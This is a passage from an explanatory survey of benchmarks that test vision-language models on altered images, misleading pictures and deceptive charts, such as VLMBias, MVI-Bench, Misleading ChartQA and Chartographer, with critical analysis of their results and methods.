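The share of mislabelled questions in the test depends heavily on how many models have to fail a question for it to be included. If each of four models independently fails 10% of the good questions among the same 1,000 candidates, at least one model fails on about 327 of them, and the 50 mislabelled questions would make up 13% of the test. If all four had to fail, we would expect fewer than one good question to qualify, so nearly all of the test would be mislabelled questions. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual difference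 would be smaller. But when every good model gets a question "wrong", its label is worth rechecking before the question is counted as hard.

Having people who didn't write the questions check them is a more direct way to remove mislabelled ones. If these checkers remove 45 of the 50 mislabelled questions and keep all 95 real failures, the mislabelled share falls from about a third to 5%. In AdVQA, checkers rejected about 12% of the failures that workers claimed.

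Some developers now automate the whole search for questions that fool a model. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a larger "teacher" model looks at an image and a list of the smaller model's known weaknesses, writes new questions aimed at them, and grades the answers. This is quick, but the teacher also writes the expected answers. If it misreads the image, it may mark a correct answer wrong, add the supposed weakness to the list, and write more questions aimed at it.

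Testers can also avoid much of the exaggeration by reporting how the model did on all the valid questions people tried, including those it got right. For AdVQA, the closest figure is that 36% of attempts to fool MoViE+MCAN succeeded. That is a more useful estimate of how often the model failed when people tried to fool it than its 13.89% accuracy on only the questions that did.

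## Images that contradict familiar facts

Testers can also keep the question plain and alter the picture so that the answer a model learned in training is wrong. VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses pictures such as animals with extra legs, logos with extra stripes and chessboards with missing pieces. Five leading models of early 2025 counted perfectly on ordinary pictures but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. A model could fail because it misses the change or because it detects the change but still gives the familiar answer. Later studies try to distinguish these two causes, and there is evidence for both.

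### How VLMBias alters pictures

For the animal pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a side view of each and then added one leg. People kept one good picture per animal in which the extra leg was clear, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also changed the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, and placed the altered logos on realistic cars and shoes.

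The image generators have the same bias as the models being tested. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. They used code to draw the images in the other five domains, where an exact number is easier to control.

One of those domains, the patterned grids, needs no outside knowledge. The number of shapes per cell rises steadily from the edge of the grid to its centre, except in one cell, and the model has to count the shapes in that cell. The "familiar" answer is the number that would fit the pattern.

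The benchmark's 1,392 images consist of 464 pictures at three sizes each. Each picture has two counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", and a yes/no question, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

Vo and colleagues first checked that the models knew the subjects. All five models named the subject and gave the right count for each of 66 unaltered pictures. For optical illusions, the models had to name the illusion and recall the question and answer that usually go with it.

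### Results by domain

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, which do not. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5 and Grok-4. The table gives percentages for the two counting questions, or for a yes/no question in the case of illusions.

| Domain | Alteration | Right, five models | Familiar but wrong, five models | Right, GPT-5 |
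|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12 | 94.14 | 4.76 |
| Logos | A stripe, point or ring changed | 6.13 | 92.99 | 14.95 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 88.92 | 25.83 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 | 84.72 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 93.45 | 18.15 |
| Optical illusions | The true answer reversed (half of the pictures) | 50.87 | 49.05 | 48.48 |
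| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 | 18.15 |
| Average | | 17.05 | 75.70 | 30.72 |

The average overstates the models' accuracy because half of the illusion pictures are unaltered originals, on which the familiar answer is correct. On the altered illusions alone, accuracy was 23.74%. With that figure in place of 50.87%, the overall average falls to about 13%, and the prior-answer rate rises from 75.70% to about 80%.

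GPT-5 did better than the earlier models, mostly on chess pieces. Grok-4 averaged 17.71%, no better than o3. (Both new models have identical scores for game boards and grids, which is probably a copying error, since 18.15% isn't a possible score on the 168 board questions. The averages for these two models are therefore approximate.)

The yes/no question gave a similar result. The models correctly answered "yes" for every original but said "no" for only 25.11% of the altered pictures, so their pair accuracy is also about 25%, the rate expected from random guessing.

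The models could have scored perfectly on the original images without counting. A Go board has 19 lines each way, for example, and a model can answer "19" from memory. None of the five models got any altered Go or Sudoku board right, but we can't tell from this whether they relied on memory or can't count 20 thin lines in any picture. Plain counting errors seem to be common on the patterned grids, where about a third of the answers were neither the true number nor the one expected from the pattern. In those cases, the model had presumably miscounted or looked at the wrong cell.

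### What moves a model off the familiar answer

Vo and colleagues then varied the picture and the instructions to find out what triggers the familiar answer. Writing the subject's name above the picture, for example "Ebbinghaus illusion" or "Adidas", lowered average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%. Models that reason before answering also became less accurate, with o4-mini losing 6.56 points compared with 2.81 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Naming the subject in the question lowered accuracy too, and o4-mini fell from 44.10% to 15.62% on chess pieces.

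Removing the background had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the prior-answer rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the model to recognise the subject and fall back on prior knowledge. That seems right, but the experiment changed more than the background. They cropped the animal pictures to the legs, which also made the legs larger, and redrew some flags to look quite different from the originals.

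The share of familiar answers also fell about twice as much as the share of correct answers rose, while other wrong answers grew from 7% to 27%. So when the models stopped giving the familiar answer, they gave a different wrong number about half the time.

An experiment with hints supports the same conclusion. Vo and colleagues showed two models a normal animal and a five-legged one, each labeled with its number of legs, and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The hints cut o4-mini's rate of familiar answers from 97.25% to 13.04%, but only raised its accuracy from 0.18% to 8.30%. Nearly 80% of its answers were then neither the usual number nor the correct one. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. However, three quarters of the animals in the test had five legs, so a model could have done well by answering "5" after the warning without counting.

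General advice did little. Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.70.

Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by the number of reasoning tokens used. As that number increased, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined, while the prior-answer rate kept falling. They attribute the decline to "overthinking", but the groups contain different questions, which could also explain the pattern. A model probably reasons longer about a chessboard, where these models do fairly well, than about a dog, and longest on questions it has trouble answering. o3 used no reasoning tokens for 36.1% of its answers. A fairer test would give the same model the same questions with different limits on reasoning.

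In ChatGPT, o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge the picture, but it did so on only 29.66% of the questions. Doing so helped, and it got about half of those questions right. Even with these tools, it answered only 8.33% of the animal questions correctly.

The best results on animals came from much smaller models trained to point at objects. Moondream-2B counts legs by returning a position for each one it finds, and it scored 74.36% on the altered animals. Molmo-72B scored 90.11% on the animal questions it answered by pointing. These models did poorly on some other images (Moondream got none of the grids right), but their animal results show that a model can find the extra legs.

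### Checking knowledge and perception separately

A good test would show that the model knows the familiar fact and can see the relevant detail before showing that it fails when the two conflict. VLind-Bench first checks a model's knowledge and perception, so that a wrong answer about the odd picture is easier to attribute to a language prior. It uses yes/no questions, and Vo and colleagues list GPT-4o as the best model on it, at 89.4%. That is far above any score on VLMBias, perhaps because recognising an odd scene is easier than counting a small part of one. A model that can recognise a dog may not be able to count its legs, so a perception check has to test the same skill as the main question.

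CDH-Bench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, pairs each of its 300 altered pictures with an ordinary one that has the same subject, pose, background and style. Models get exactly the same question about both. A third of the pairs are about numbers, such as a hand with six fingers. Another third are about relations, such as mice hunting cats, and the rest are about properties such as colour, material and temperature. Seven of the eight models did worse on the altered pictures when answering yes/no questions, and all eight did worse on them in multiple choice.

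The counting results show how far recent models differ. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 100 counting pairs.

| Model | Yes/no, ordinary → altered | Multiple choice, ordinary → altered |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 87 → 96 | 80 → 79 |
| doubao-seed-1.8 | 93 → 80 | 88 → 71 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 99 → 76 | 93 → 47 |
| gpt-5.4 | 97 → 61 | 90 → 48 |

These scores are much higher than those on VLMBias. The models are newer, but the questions are also easier, since both the yes/no and multiple-choice questions include the altered number.

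As with its yes/no results, Gemini's one-point drop in multiple choice partly reflects weak scores on the ordinary pictures, where Kimi beats it by 13 points. The wording of the questions may partly explain these weak scores. One question, "What is unusual about the hands in this image?", has "Both hands have 5 fingers" as the correct option for the ordinary picture. Having five fingers isn't unusual, so a literal reading of the question points to another answer. On the altered picture, the same wording reveals that something is odd.

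Some of the properties are also hard to see. One pair contrasts light, airy foam with dense, heavy foam, but a picture may not show how heavy a block of foam is, in which case the familiar answer is the sensible one. Errors on properties were the most likely to follow common knowledge. For gpt-5.4, 88% of the wrong answers on altered properties were the familiar one, compared with 54% on counting.

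*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also uses pairs of original and altered pictures, and tests whether a closer view of the altered part helps. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, covers missing objects, counting, fashion items, everyday products and brain scans. In the scans, the tumour region is replaced with the same region from another type of MRI scan, so the tumour no longer matches the brain around it. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%.

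These drops aren't comparable with those on VLMBias because Sun and colleagues' main prompts state the usual fact before the question. This is meant as a stress test, but a wrong answer could come from that reminder as well as from the model's own prior.

In the second part of the study, the model got the same picture and question, plus a crop, an enlarged panel, a box or an outline marking the relevant part. None of these contained text or named the change. Crops and enlarged panels helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. This suggests that the open models don't struggle simply because the detail is too small. It also limits what we can infer from the gain that Vo and colleagues got by removing backgrounds, since some of it may have come from making the subject hard to recognise.

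*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids questions about small details. A language model wrote captions for impossible or unlikely scenes, such as a floating piano, a gorilla living underwater or a cat larger than a house, and an image generator made pictures from the captions. Five people then reviewed 18,000 candidates and removed pictures that didn't match their captions, pictures in which the relevant object was small or in the background, and questions that gave away the answer ("What color is the green tiger in the image?"). The resulting benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 questions. The best model scored about 60%, and people scored 96.04%.

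The questions cover each object's type, colour and number, the objects' relative positions, and which description fits the odd scene. Some of these have little to do with a familiar fact. If a purple lion stands beside a piano, for example, the language prior doesn't favour left or right. The 36-point gap between the best model and people therefore includes ordinary weaknesses in spatial reasoning and counting. Lin and colleagues also report that models did about 37% worse than on regular image tasks, but comparing different tasks is less informative than comparing matched pictures.

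### Whether the extra leg gets lost inside the model

If the image encoder's vectors don't contain information about the fifth leg, the language model can't report it. Researchers have tested whether the vectors contain this information by examining them directly.

Vo and colleagues tested a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, on 6,594 generated pictures of mammals with four or five legs. A simple classifier trained on the image encoder's output distinguished the two groups with 95.26% accuracy, and one trained on the output of the language model's last layer reached 89.08%. But the complete model was right only 49.71% of the time, because it answered "4" for almost every five-legged animal. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with remembered knowledge.

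There are two problems with this conclusion. The five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of legs. The complete model also had only 65.52% accuracy at telling four plain rectangles from five, although the classifier reached 99.42% on the encoder's output. Since there is no familiar number of rectangles to expect in a picture, at least part of the model's trouble with legs is that it counts badly.

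Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, avoided the first problem. They took the image vectors from the last layer of three small models and trained a separate network to redraw the picture from them. They trained this network only on ordinary photographs, so it should draw a fifth leg only if the vectors encoded one. Two people then counted the legs on the redrawn animals from VLMBias. The altered number of legs was still present in 93.4% to 97.8% of the pictures, depending on the model. Yet the three models answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly.

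This is good evidence that information about the extra leg is not lost, at least in small models. But a vector can encode the leg without the model having counted it. The experiment doesn't distinguish a model that counts poorly, which would fail even with perfect visual information, from one that counts five legs but answers "4".

Li and colleagues also measured how well models can switch between the picture and their own knowledge when instructed. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 altered pictures, each with one question and two instructions. Under "Consider only the image", the right answer is what the picture shows, and under "Ignore the image", the right answer is the usual fact. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both instructions. This is a form of pair accuracy in which only the instruction changes.

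Six open models averaged 14.7%, counting an answer as right if the model gave it a higher probability than the alternative. Random guessing would score 25%, but the models tended to give the same answer regardless of the instruction. For colour and size, they mostly followed the picture, even when told to ignore it, which matches the finding by Golovanevsky and colleagues that models usually identify the colour of recoloured strawberries correctly. For counting and weight, they mostly relied on prior knowledge. It is therefore too general to say that models ignore the image.

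Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only on questions about place and time, such as what surrounds the Eiffel Tower in a picture that puts it in a desert. Average pair accuracy rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. The models also improved a lot on colour, which the fine-tuning questions didn't cover, so they seem to have learned something general about following the two instructions. Counting improved less, and weight hardly at all. For weight, the model has to infer from a balance scale that the pencil is heavier than the basketball, rather than read the answer directly from the picture.

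They also gave the models each altered fact as a sentence instead of a picture. The models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture only 45.7% of the time. They were about equally good at ignoring the sentence and the picture (69.5% and 68.9%). So the models can answer against their prior knowledge when the altered fact is in text, and their difficulty is in using the picture. The comparison favours text, since the sentence states the answer, while the models have to interpret the picture.

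*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) uses pictures that contradict common knowledge to find which parts of a model determine whether it follows the picture or its stored knowledge. It traces the outcome to a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information from one part of the input to another. By strengthening or weakening these heads, the researchers could steer the model towards either source. The heads that steer it towards the picture also attend to the region with the odd detail.

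Li and colleagues similarly found that, in all six models, a narrow band of layers in the middle or upper part of the network determined whether the answer followed the picture or the model's knowledge. They could also shift this balance by changing the model's internal vectors along one learned direction. This raised average pair accuracy to 37.7% with no instruction in the prompt, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Developers can therefore make a model rely more on the picture, but this kind of adjustment can't make it better at reading the picture.

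### Is the familiar answer a mistake?

The most obvious objection to all these tests is that such pictures are rare in real life. Models that scored 2% when counting the legs of five-legged animals scored 100% on ordinary photographs. The benchmarks measure how models handle unusual images, but not how often such images come up.

Another objection is that the changes may be too small to see. Vo and colleagues tested this for images of animals by showing 78 people ten pictures each, half of them altered, for a fixed time.

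| Viewing time | People, altered pictures right (%) | People, familiar but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00 | 34.44 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00 | 17.50 |
| 1 second | 82.86 | 14.29 |
| 2 seconds | 93.75 | 5.00 |

After two seconds, people got nearly all of them right, while the five models got 2.12%. So the extra legs are easy to see. The pointing models' results and the human score on ContraSense support this. Making the pictures larger hardly helped the models, whose average accuracy was 15.43% at the smallest size and 18.28% at the largest.

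The objection still partly applies to other parts of VLMBias. Accuracy was 17.57% on shoe logos but only 0.44% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. People didn't take the tests with car logos, flags or game boards, and many would probably miss a twentieth line on a Go board unless they counted carefully. A human score for every domain would show which failures are specific to models.

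The hardest objection to answer is that a prior is often the right guess. Suppose one in 10,000 dogs in pictures has five legs, and a model's visual system counts five legs on 90% of the five-legged dogs and, by mistake, on 2% of the four-legged ones. In a million pictures, it counts five legs correctly 90 times and wrongly 19,998 times. A count of five is therefore right less than half a percent of the time, so the model should answer "4" even when its visual system counts five.

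On a test in which half of the dogs have five legs, the same reading of "5" would be right 98% of the time, so "5" would be a much better answer than "4". The model's visual accuracy is the same in both cases. It fails the test because its answers are suited to pictures from ordinary life, which are what most users give it.

This defence of relying on prior knowledge works only if the model perceives the picture unreliably. For a reading of "five" to be more likely right than wrong in ordinary life, the rate of false "five" readings would have to drop from 2% to below about 0.009%. People also know that dogs have four legs, but when they have two seconds to look, they rightly trust their eyes. When they had only a fifth of a second, they gave the familiar answer a third of the time. Relying on prior knowledge is reasonable when the view is poor, so the fault in these models is that they get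 so little information from a clear picture.

It also matters who is asking, because people don't usually ask how many legs a dog has unless something about it looks odd. If one in ten of the dogs that people ask about had five legs, a reading of "five" would be right 83% of the time, even if the model's perception were no more accurate. Chen and colleagues give the example of an X-ray of a hand with six fingers, where the unusual detail is what a radiologist should report. Similarly, someone checking shoes for fake logos is looking for the fourth stripe. A prior learned from everyday pictures is wrong for these users and leads to errors in the cases they care about most.

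Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 how confident they were in their answers. Their average stated confidence was 91.25%, but only 17.89% of the answers were right. Such confidence would be justified for everyday pictures, but it gives someone with an unusual picture no reason to check the answer.

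## Images that mislead by appearance: look-alikes and charts

A stool shaped like a mushroom, a mirror, and a chart with an upside-down axis can all be misread because of how they look, though none of them contradicts a familiar fact. Models got the five-legged dogs in VLMBias wrong because of what they knew about dogs. Here the error comes from the picture, and common knowledge can help correct it. For example, someone who knows how mirrors work won't count a reflection as a second person.

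### MVI-Bench: the same question with and without a misleading cue

*MVI-Bench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 624 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question and the same four options, but only one picture contains a misleading cue. At least one of the wrong options is what a viewer fooled by the cue would choose. There are three levels of cue:

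- **Concept.** One thing looks like another, such as stools that look like mushrooms, or a flat picture looks like a real object. In one real case, a vehicle's vision system mistook the contents of an advertising billboard for objects on the road, and the vehicle braked.
- **Attribute.** A surface looks like a different material, as plastic can look like wood.
- **Relationship.** The arrangement of the scene is misleading. A mirror shows an object twice, one book covers part of another so that the two look like one, or an odd perspective creates an illusion.

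About 81% of the misleading pictures are photographs from social media, and an image generator made the rest. Only 24% of the normal pictures are unedited photographs. Annotators made the others by editing a photograph or generated picture, usually to remove the misleading cue. This keeps the two pictures in a pair similar, but it means that only normal pictures are edited. Removing an object or a reflection can also simplify a picture, so part of the difference in scores may come from the normal pictures being less cluttered.

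The main measure, called MVI-Sensitivity, is the same relative drop that CDH-Bench reports, except that it treats a gain in accuracy like a loss:

sensitivity = |Acc_n − Acc_m| / Acc_n

where Acc_n is accuracy on normal pictures and Acc_m is accuracy on misleading ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.54% on the normal pictures in the mirror category and 54.81% on the misleading ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 31.73/86.54, or 36.67%.

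As on CDH-Bench, a small drop can also reflect weak scores on the normal pictures. On pictures where one object hides part of another, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest sensitivity of all, at 9.38%, compared with 15.86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Pro was right more often on both the normal pictures (78% vs. 61%) and the misleading ones (66% vs. 55%).

### How thinning out the easy items changed the scores

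The benchmark started with 1,578 items. Its developers ran two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on all of them. They then removed a random portion of the easy pairs, those in which both models got both pictures right, which left 1,248 items. The selection problem is milder than in AdVQA because hard items stayed in whether or not a model had failed them.

Both small models are among the 18 that the developers tested, so the effect on their scores can be estimated. InternVL3-2B got 39.6% of the remaining 624 misleading pictures right. Adding back the 165 removed pairs, which it had answered correctly, raises its accuracy to about 52% and lowers its sensitivity from 48% to about 35%. Removing the pairs probably affected larger models' scores too, but by an unknown amount. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often models misread such pictures.

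### Results for 18 models

GPT-5 Chat had the highest accuracy on misleading pictures, at 63.8%, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest overall sensitivity, where lower is better, at 20.8%. Molmo-7B, a small open model, was worst on both measures, with 37.7% accuracy and 48.7% sensitivity. Four students with five seconds per question averaged 98.2% on the misleading pictures, so people can see through the cues easily.

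The table gives accuracy in percent on normal and then misleading pictures.

| What misleads | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Molmo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A look-alike object | 83.8 → 70.5 | 86.7 → 73.3 | 90.5 → 67.6 | 82.5 → 49.5 |
| A picture of an object | 84.1 → 70.1 | 81.3 → 74.8 | 79.4 → 64.5 | 70.1 → 23.4 |
| Material | 84.5 → 59.2 | 68.0 → 55.0 | 81.0 → 66.0 | 65.1 → 35.0 |
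| A mirror | 85.6 → 70.2 | 86.5 → 67.3 | 86.5 → 54.8 | 80.8 → 21.2 |
| A partly hidden object | 69.5 → 51.4 | 67.6 → 49.5 | 78.1 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 48.6 |
| An illusion | 90.0 → 61.0 | 88.0 → 58.0 | 91.0 → 58.0 | 79.0 → 49.0 |

*MVI-Bench* identifies spatial reasoning as a critical weakness, mainly because of the results for mirrors and partly hidden objects. Mirrors seem especially hard for small models, several of which scored no better than about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. But GPT-5 Chat did about as well with mirrors as with look-alike objects, and lost far more accuracy on illusions and materials. In the category of partly hidden objects, even the normal pictures were hard for the models, though people got all of them right.

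### Perception or reasoning?

To find out why models fail, the developers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a written description of each picture along with the picture. Without descriptions, the model got 46.0% of the misleading pictures right. Its own descriptions made no difference overall, but descriptions by GPT-4.1 raised its accuracy to 53.9%. The developers take this as evidence that poor perception is a key cause of the errors.

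Qwen's score didn't change when it was given its own descriptions, which is a useful control because it shows that extra text alone doesn't help. But GPT-4.1's descriptions may include inferences as well as perception. If one mentions "stools shaped like mushrooms", GPT-4.1 has already identified the look-alike, and Qwen only has to read the answer in the text.

Another comparison in the benchmark suggests that the language model matters at least as much. The Qwen2.5-VL models come in several sizes with the same image encoder, and accuracy on misleading pictures rose from 46.0% for the 7B version to 57.2% for the 72B version. This 11-point gain is larger than the eight points gained from GPT-4.1's descriptions.

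Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 52.1% to 63.1%, with a gain of 27 points on mirrors, but barely changed GPT-5's score and slightly lowered that of SAIL-VL2-8B, an open model. In one example, a SAIL-VL model said that a girl was holding six balloons when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it counted the colours in a description of the picture and answered five.

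GPT-5 Chat without extended reasoning also scored 0.64 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with it, and the developers conclude from this that reasoning depends on good perception. However, the gap amounts to four pictures, and the models come from different companies. Perception clearly matters, but these experiments don't show that it is the main bottleneck.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

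In about 4% of cases, a model got the misleading picture right and its normal counterpart wrong. *MVI-Bench* attributes these cases to spurious correlations. In the main example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to count the books in a picture of two overlapping books and a receipt. It correctly answered "2", but had apparently counted the two books as one and the receipt as another. It also answered "2" for the normal picture, which shows one book.

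To check this, the developers measured which parts of the picture received more of the model's attention for this question than when it was asked to describe the picture. They then covered the receipt, one of the high-attention areas, and the answer changed. The correct answer isn't evidence that the model can count books, because it depended on the receipt.

It is less clear how many of the other cases have this explanation, because luck alone could produce about as many. If a model gets a fifth of the normal pictures wrong and guesses among the four options on their misleading counterparts, it will be right on a quarter of those, or 5% of all pairs. To help separate the two explanations, one could count how often the answer changes when the suspicious area is covered and how often it changes when a random area of the same size is covered.

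### Charts designed to mislead

Among misleading images, charts are the most likely to matter in practice, because people use models to summarise financial reports and scientific papers. In 2020, Georgia's public health department published a bar chart of COVID-19 cases with the bars sorted by height instead of date, so cases seemed to be falling steadily. A reader who checked the dates could see that the order was wrong.

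Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, describe 21 misleading designs of this kind and a benchmark, Misleading ChartQA, presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP. Experts wrote sample questions for 60 combinations of design and chart type. GPT-4o then produced variations by changing the data, the plotting code and the questions. After people removed faulty items, 3,026 questions remained. Each has four options, including the answer the misleading design suggests, so researchers can distinguish models that are misled by the design from models that are wrong for some other reason.

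The table gives average results in percent for the four groups of designs. Random guessing would give about 25% in both columns.

| What the designer manipulates | Examples | Right | Fell for the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Showing only a favourable subset, or totals where rates would be fairer | 29.7 | 42.1 |
| Annotation | Labels that contradict the data, or a missing scale | 38.0 | 31.4 |
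| Visual encoding | Bar heights that don't match the values | 41.0 | 26.8 |
| Scale | A cut-off or inverted axis, or two different axes on one chart | 34.2 | 34.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at noticing visual errors than at reasoning about how the data has been selected or arranged. The group averages fit this, but the most misleading feature was a visual one, an axis or legend that ran in an unusual direction. With these charts, models chose the misleading answer 66.9% of the time and the right one 24.5% of the time. Only 8.6% of answers were wrong in some other way, so the models usually read the shape of the chart and ignored the scale.

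The preprint covers 16 models and a sample of 605 questions. InternVL2.5-78B scored highest at 47.95%, GPT-4o scored 34.91%, and the smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, scored 21.46%. People had averaged 39% in an earlier study with different questions, so human performance is a much lower standard here than on MVI-Bench. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2026) also note in *Automating the detection of misleading visualizations* that such charts frequently deceive both people and models.

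These scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the misleading design, because the benchmark doesn't include a non-misleading version of each chart. Chen and colleagues compare them with scores of around 90% on other chart tests, but those tests ask different questions. The prompt also includes a warning that the chart is "potentially misleading", which people rarely get. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on misleading charts fell on average to the level of random guessing. Redrawing the chart or converting it to a table first improved accuracy by up to 19.6 points.

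### Newer models and a more suspicious reader

The 2025 scores are out of date. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the benchmark's official test set of 305 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.2% and o4-mini 55.1%. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong, it still chose the trap answer about two thirds of the time, twice as often as if it had picked randomly among the wrong options.

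They also built ChartCynics, a system that checks a chart before answering. One part looks at enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes without seeing the question, and reports anything suspicious. Another part extracts the text and numbers. A final step combines their outputs and has to explain why the tempting answer is wrong. ChartCynics raised Gemini 3.1 Pro to 81.3% and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B from 45.6% to 60.7%, or 74.4% with further training.

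In one of their smaller experiments, giving Qwen3-VL-8B only the enlarged crops reduced its ordinary errors from 20.7% to 15.4%, but the share of answers that fell for the trap stayed at 27.2%. A closer view therefore helped the model read the chart but didn't make it less likely to be misled. The model's accuracy without crops was 52.1% in this experiment and 45.6% in the main results, a difference they don't explain.

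Without training, the full system lowered the trap rate only to 24.3%. Training on the benchmark's own training questions, with a heavy penalty for choosing the trap, lowered it to 11.2%. The trained model may partly have learned what this benchmark's traps look like. It also improved from 35.5% to 64.6% on 110 misleading charts from earlier studies, which suggests that some of what it learned is more general. However, both collections draw on the same earlier test of how people read misleading charts, which weakens that evidence.

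A system trained to be suspicious could also start doubting honest charts. Zhang and colleagues tested the untrained version of ChartCynics on 122 ordinary charts, where it scored 94.3%, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a specialist chart model. They don't report how the model used in ChartCynics scores without the extra checks, which is the relevant comparison because ChartMoE is a different model.

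### Chartographer: the same question about new data

A model can also correctly answer a question about a chart that isn't misleading without reading the chart properly, for example because it saw the chart and the answer in training. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by keeping the question and changing the data. The new charts have the same type, layout and labels, and are not designed to mislead.

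Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 turns an existing chart into a table of data and a program that draws it. It compares the result with the original and revises it up to five times, and people check the difficult cases.
2. The program redraws the chart with the original data, as a control.
3. A second program generates ten new sets of data, and the first draws a chart from each.
4. A third program calculates the correct answer from each new set of data.

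Jiang and colleagues did this for 440 questions from three existing tests: ChartQA (mostly conventional charts), CharXiv (scientific figures) and ChartMuseum (including maps, timelines and infographics). They then tested 15 models.

On ChartMuseum, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% on the original charts, 71.8% on the redrawn ones and 55.4% on those with new data, so redrawing alone did not lower its score. On CharXiv, average accuracy for the commercial models was slightly higher with new data than on the originals (61.6% versus 59.2%). But when these models had answered the original correctly, they still got 27% of its new versions wrong. These losses don't show in the average because the models also got some new versions right after failing the original.

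Some of these losses would happen even if nothing important changed, as with AdVQA's borderline questions, and the redrawn charts show how many. The table is calculated from the paper's counts and per-model scores, and includes only cases in which a model answered correctly on the original chart.

| Source of the chart | Also right on the redrawn chart, same data (%) | Right with new data (%) |
|---|---|---|
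| ChartQA | 95 | 90 |
| CharXiv | 83 | 67 |
| ChartMuseum | 78 | 55 |

On ChartMuseum, about half of the apparent failure to generalise also appears when only the drawing changes. The remaining 23 points come with the new data. A test with one fixed chart per question can't distinguish an unstable answer from one that works only for that chart.

The new charts may also be harder. In one example, the original chart labels the month in which a line peaks, but the new peak falls on an unlabeled month, so the model has to work out which month it is. People checked that the redrawn ChartMuseum charts were about as difficult as the originals, but there is no such check, or human score, for the charts with new data. A new chart can also change several things at once. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) changes one element at a time, such as the axis scale, the legend or the height of a bar, which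 it changes by one step on the axis.

When a model fails on new data, its wrong answer gives a clue to the cause. Jiang and colleagues call an answer stale if the model repeats its original answer, which is now wrong, and noisy if it gives a different wrong answer. For commercial models that had answered correctly on the original ChartMuseum chart, 9% of answers to the new versions were stale and 33% were noisy. On ChartQA, only 0.5% were stale.

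A stale answer could come from memory. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked which "time waster" took up the longest part of a person's life. It correctly answered "watching TV" for the original chart, then gave the same answer for a new chart where it was wrong, with an explanation that fitted the original better. Jiang and colleagues found that explanations for stale answers reused more earlier claims than explanations for noisy ones. Some of this reuse is expected, since a model that repeats an answer is likely to justify it in similar terms. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether a stale answer comes from memory or from misreading the chart.

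Memory would account for less than a quarter of the commercial models' failures on the new ChartMuseum charts, even if every stale answer came from it. In most of these failures, the models changed their answer but misread the new chart or reasoned badly about it. They did best when the answer depended on printed text. In the published example, the chart gave the number of seats for each party, and all the models correctly changed their answer from 47 to 72. The models did worse when they had to compare the lengths or positions of unlabelled shapes.

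## Questions about what is absent, false or unanswerable

Nearly all the tests so far ask about something that is in the picture. Negative examples usually don't, and they take four common forms, shown here for a photograph of a cat on a sofa:

- **Absent object:** "Is there a dog in the picture?" The answer is "no".
- **False premise:** "What colour is the dog's collar?" There is no dog.
- **Negated question:** "Which animal is not on the sofa, the cat or the dog?" The answer is "the dog".
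- **Missing evidence:** "What colour is the cat?", asked beside a blank image or a photograph of a street. Nobody could answer this from the picture.

### Absent objects

POPE, the yes/no benchmark on which contrastive decoding seemed to do so well, asks only whether an object is in the picture. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from 500 photographs in COCO, a collection whose annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every picture. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are in it and three about objects that are not. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways:

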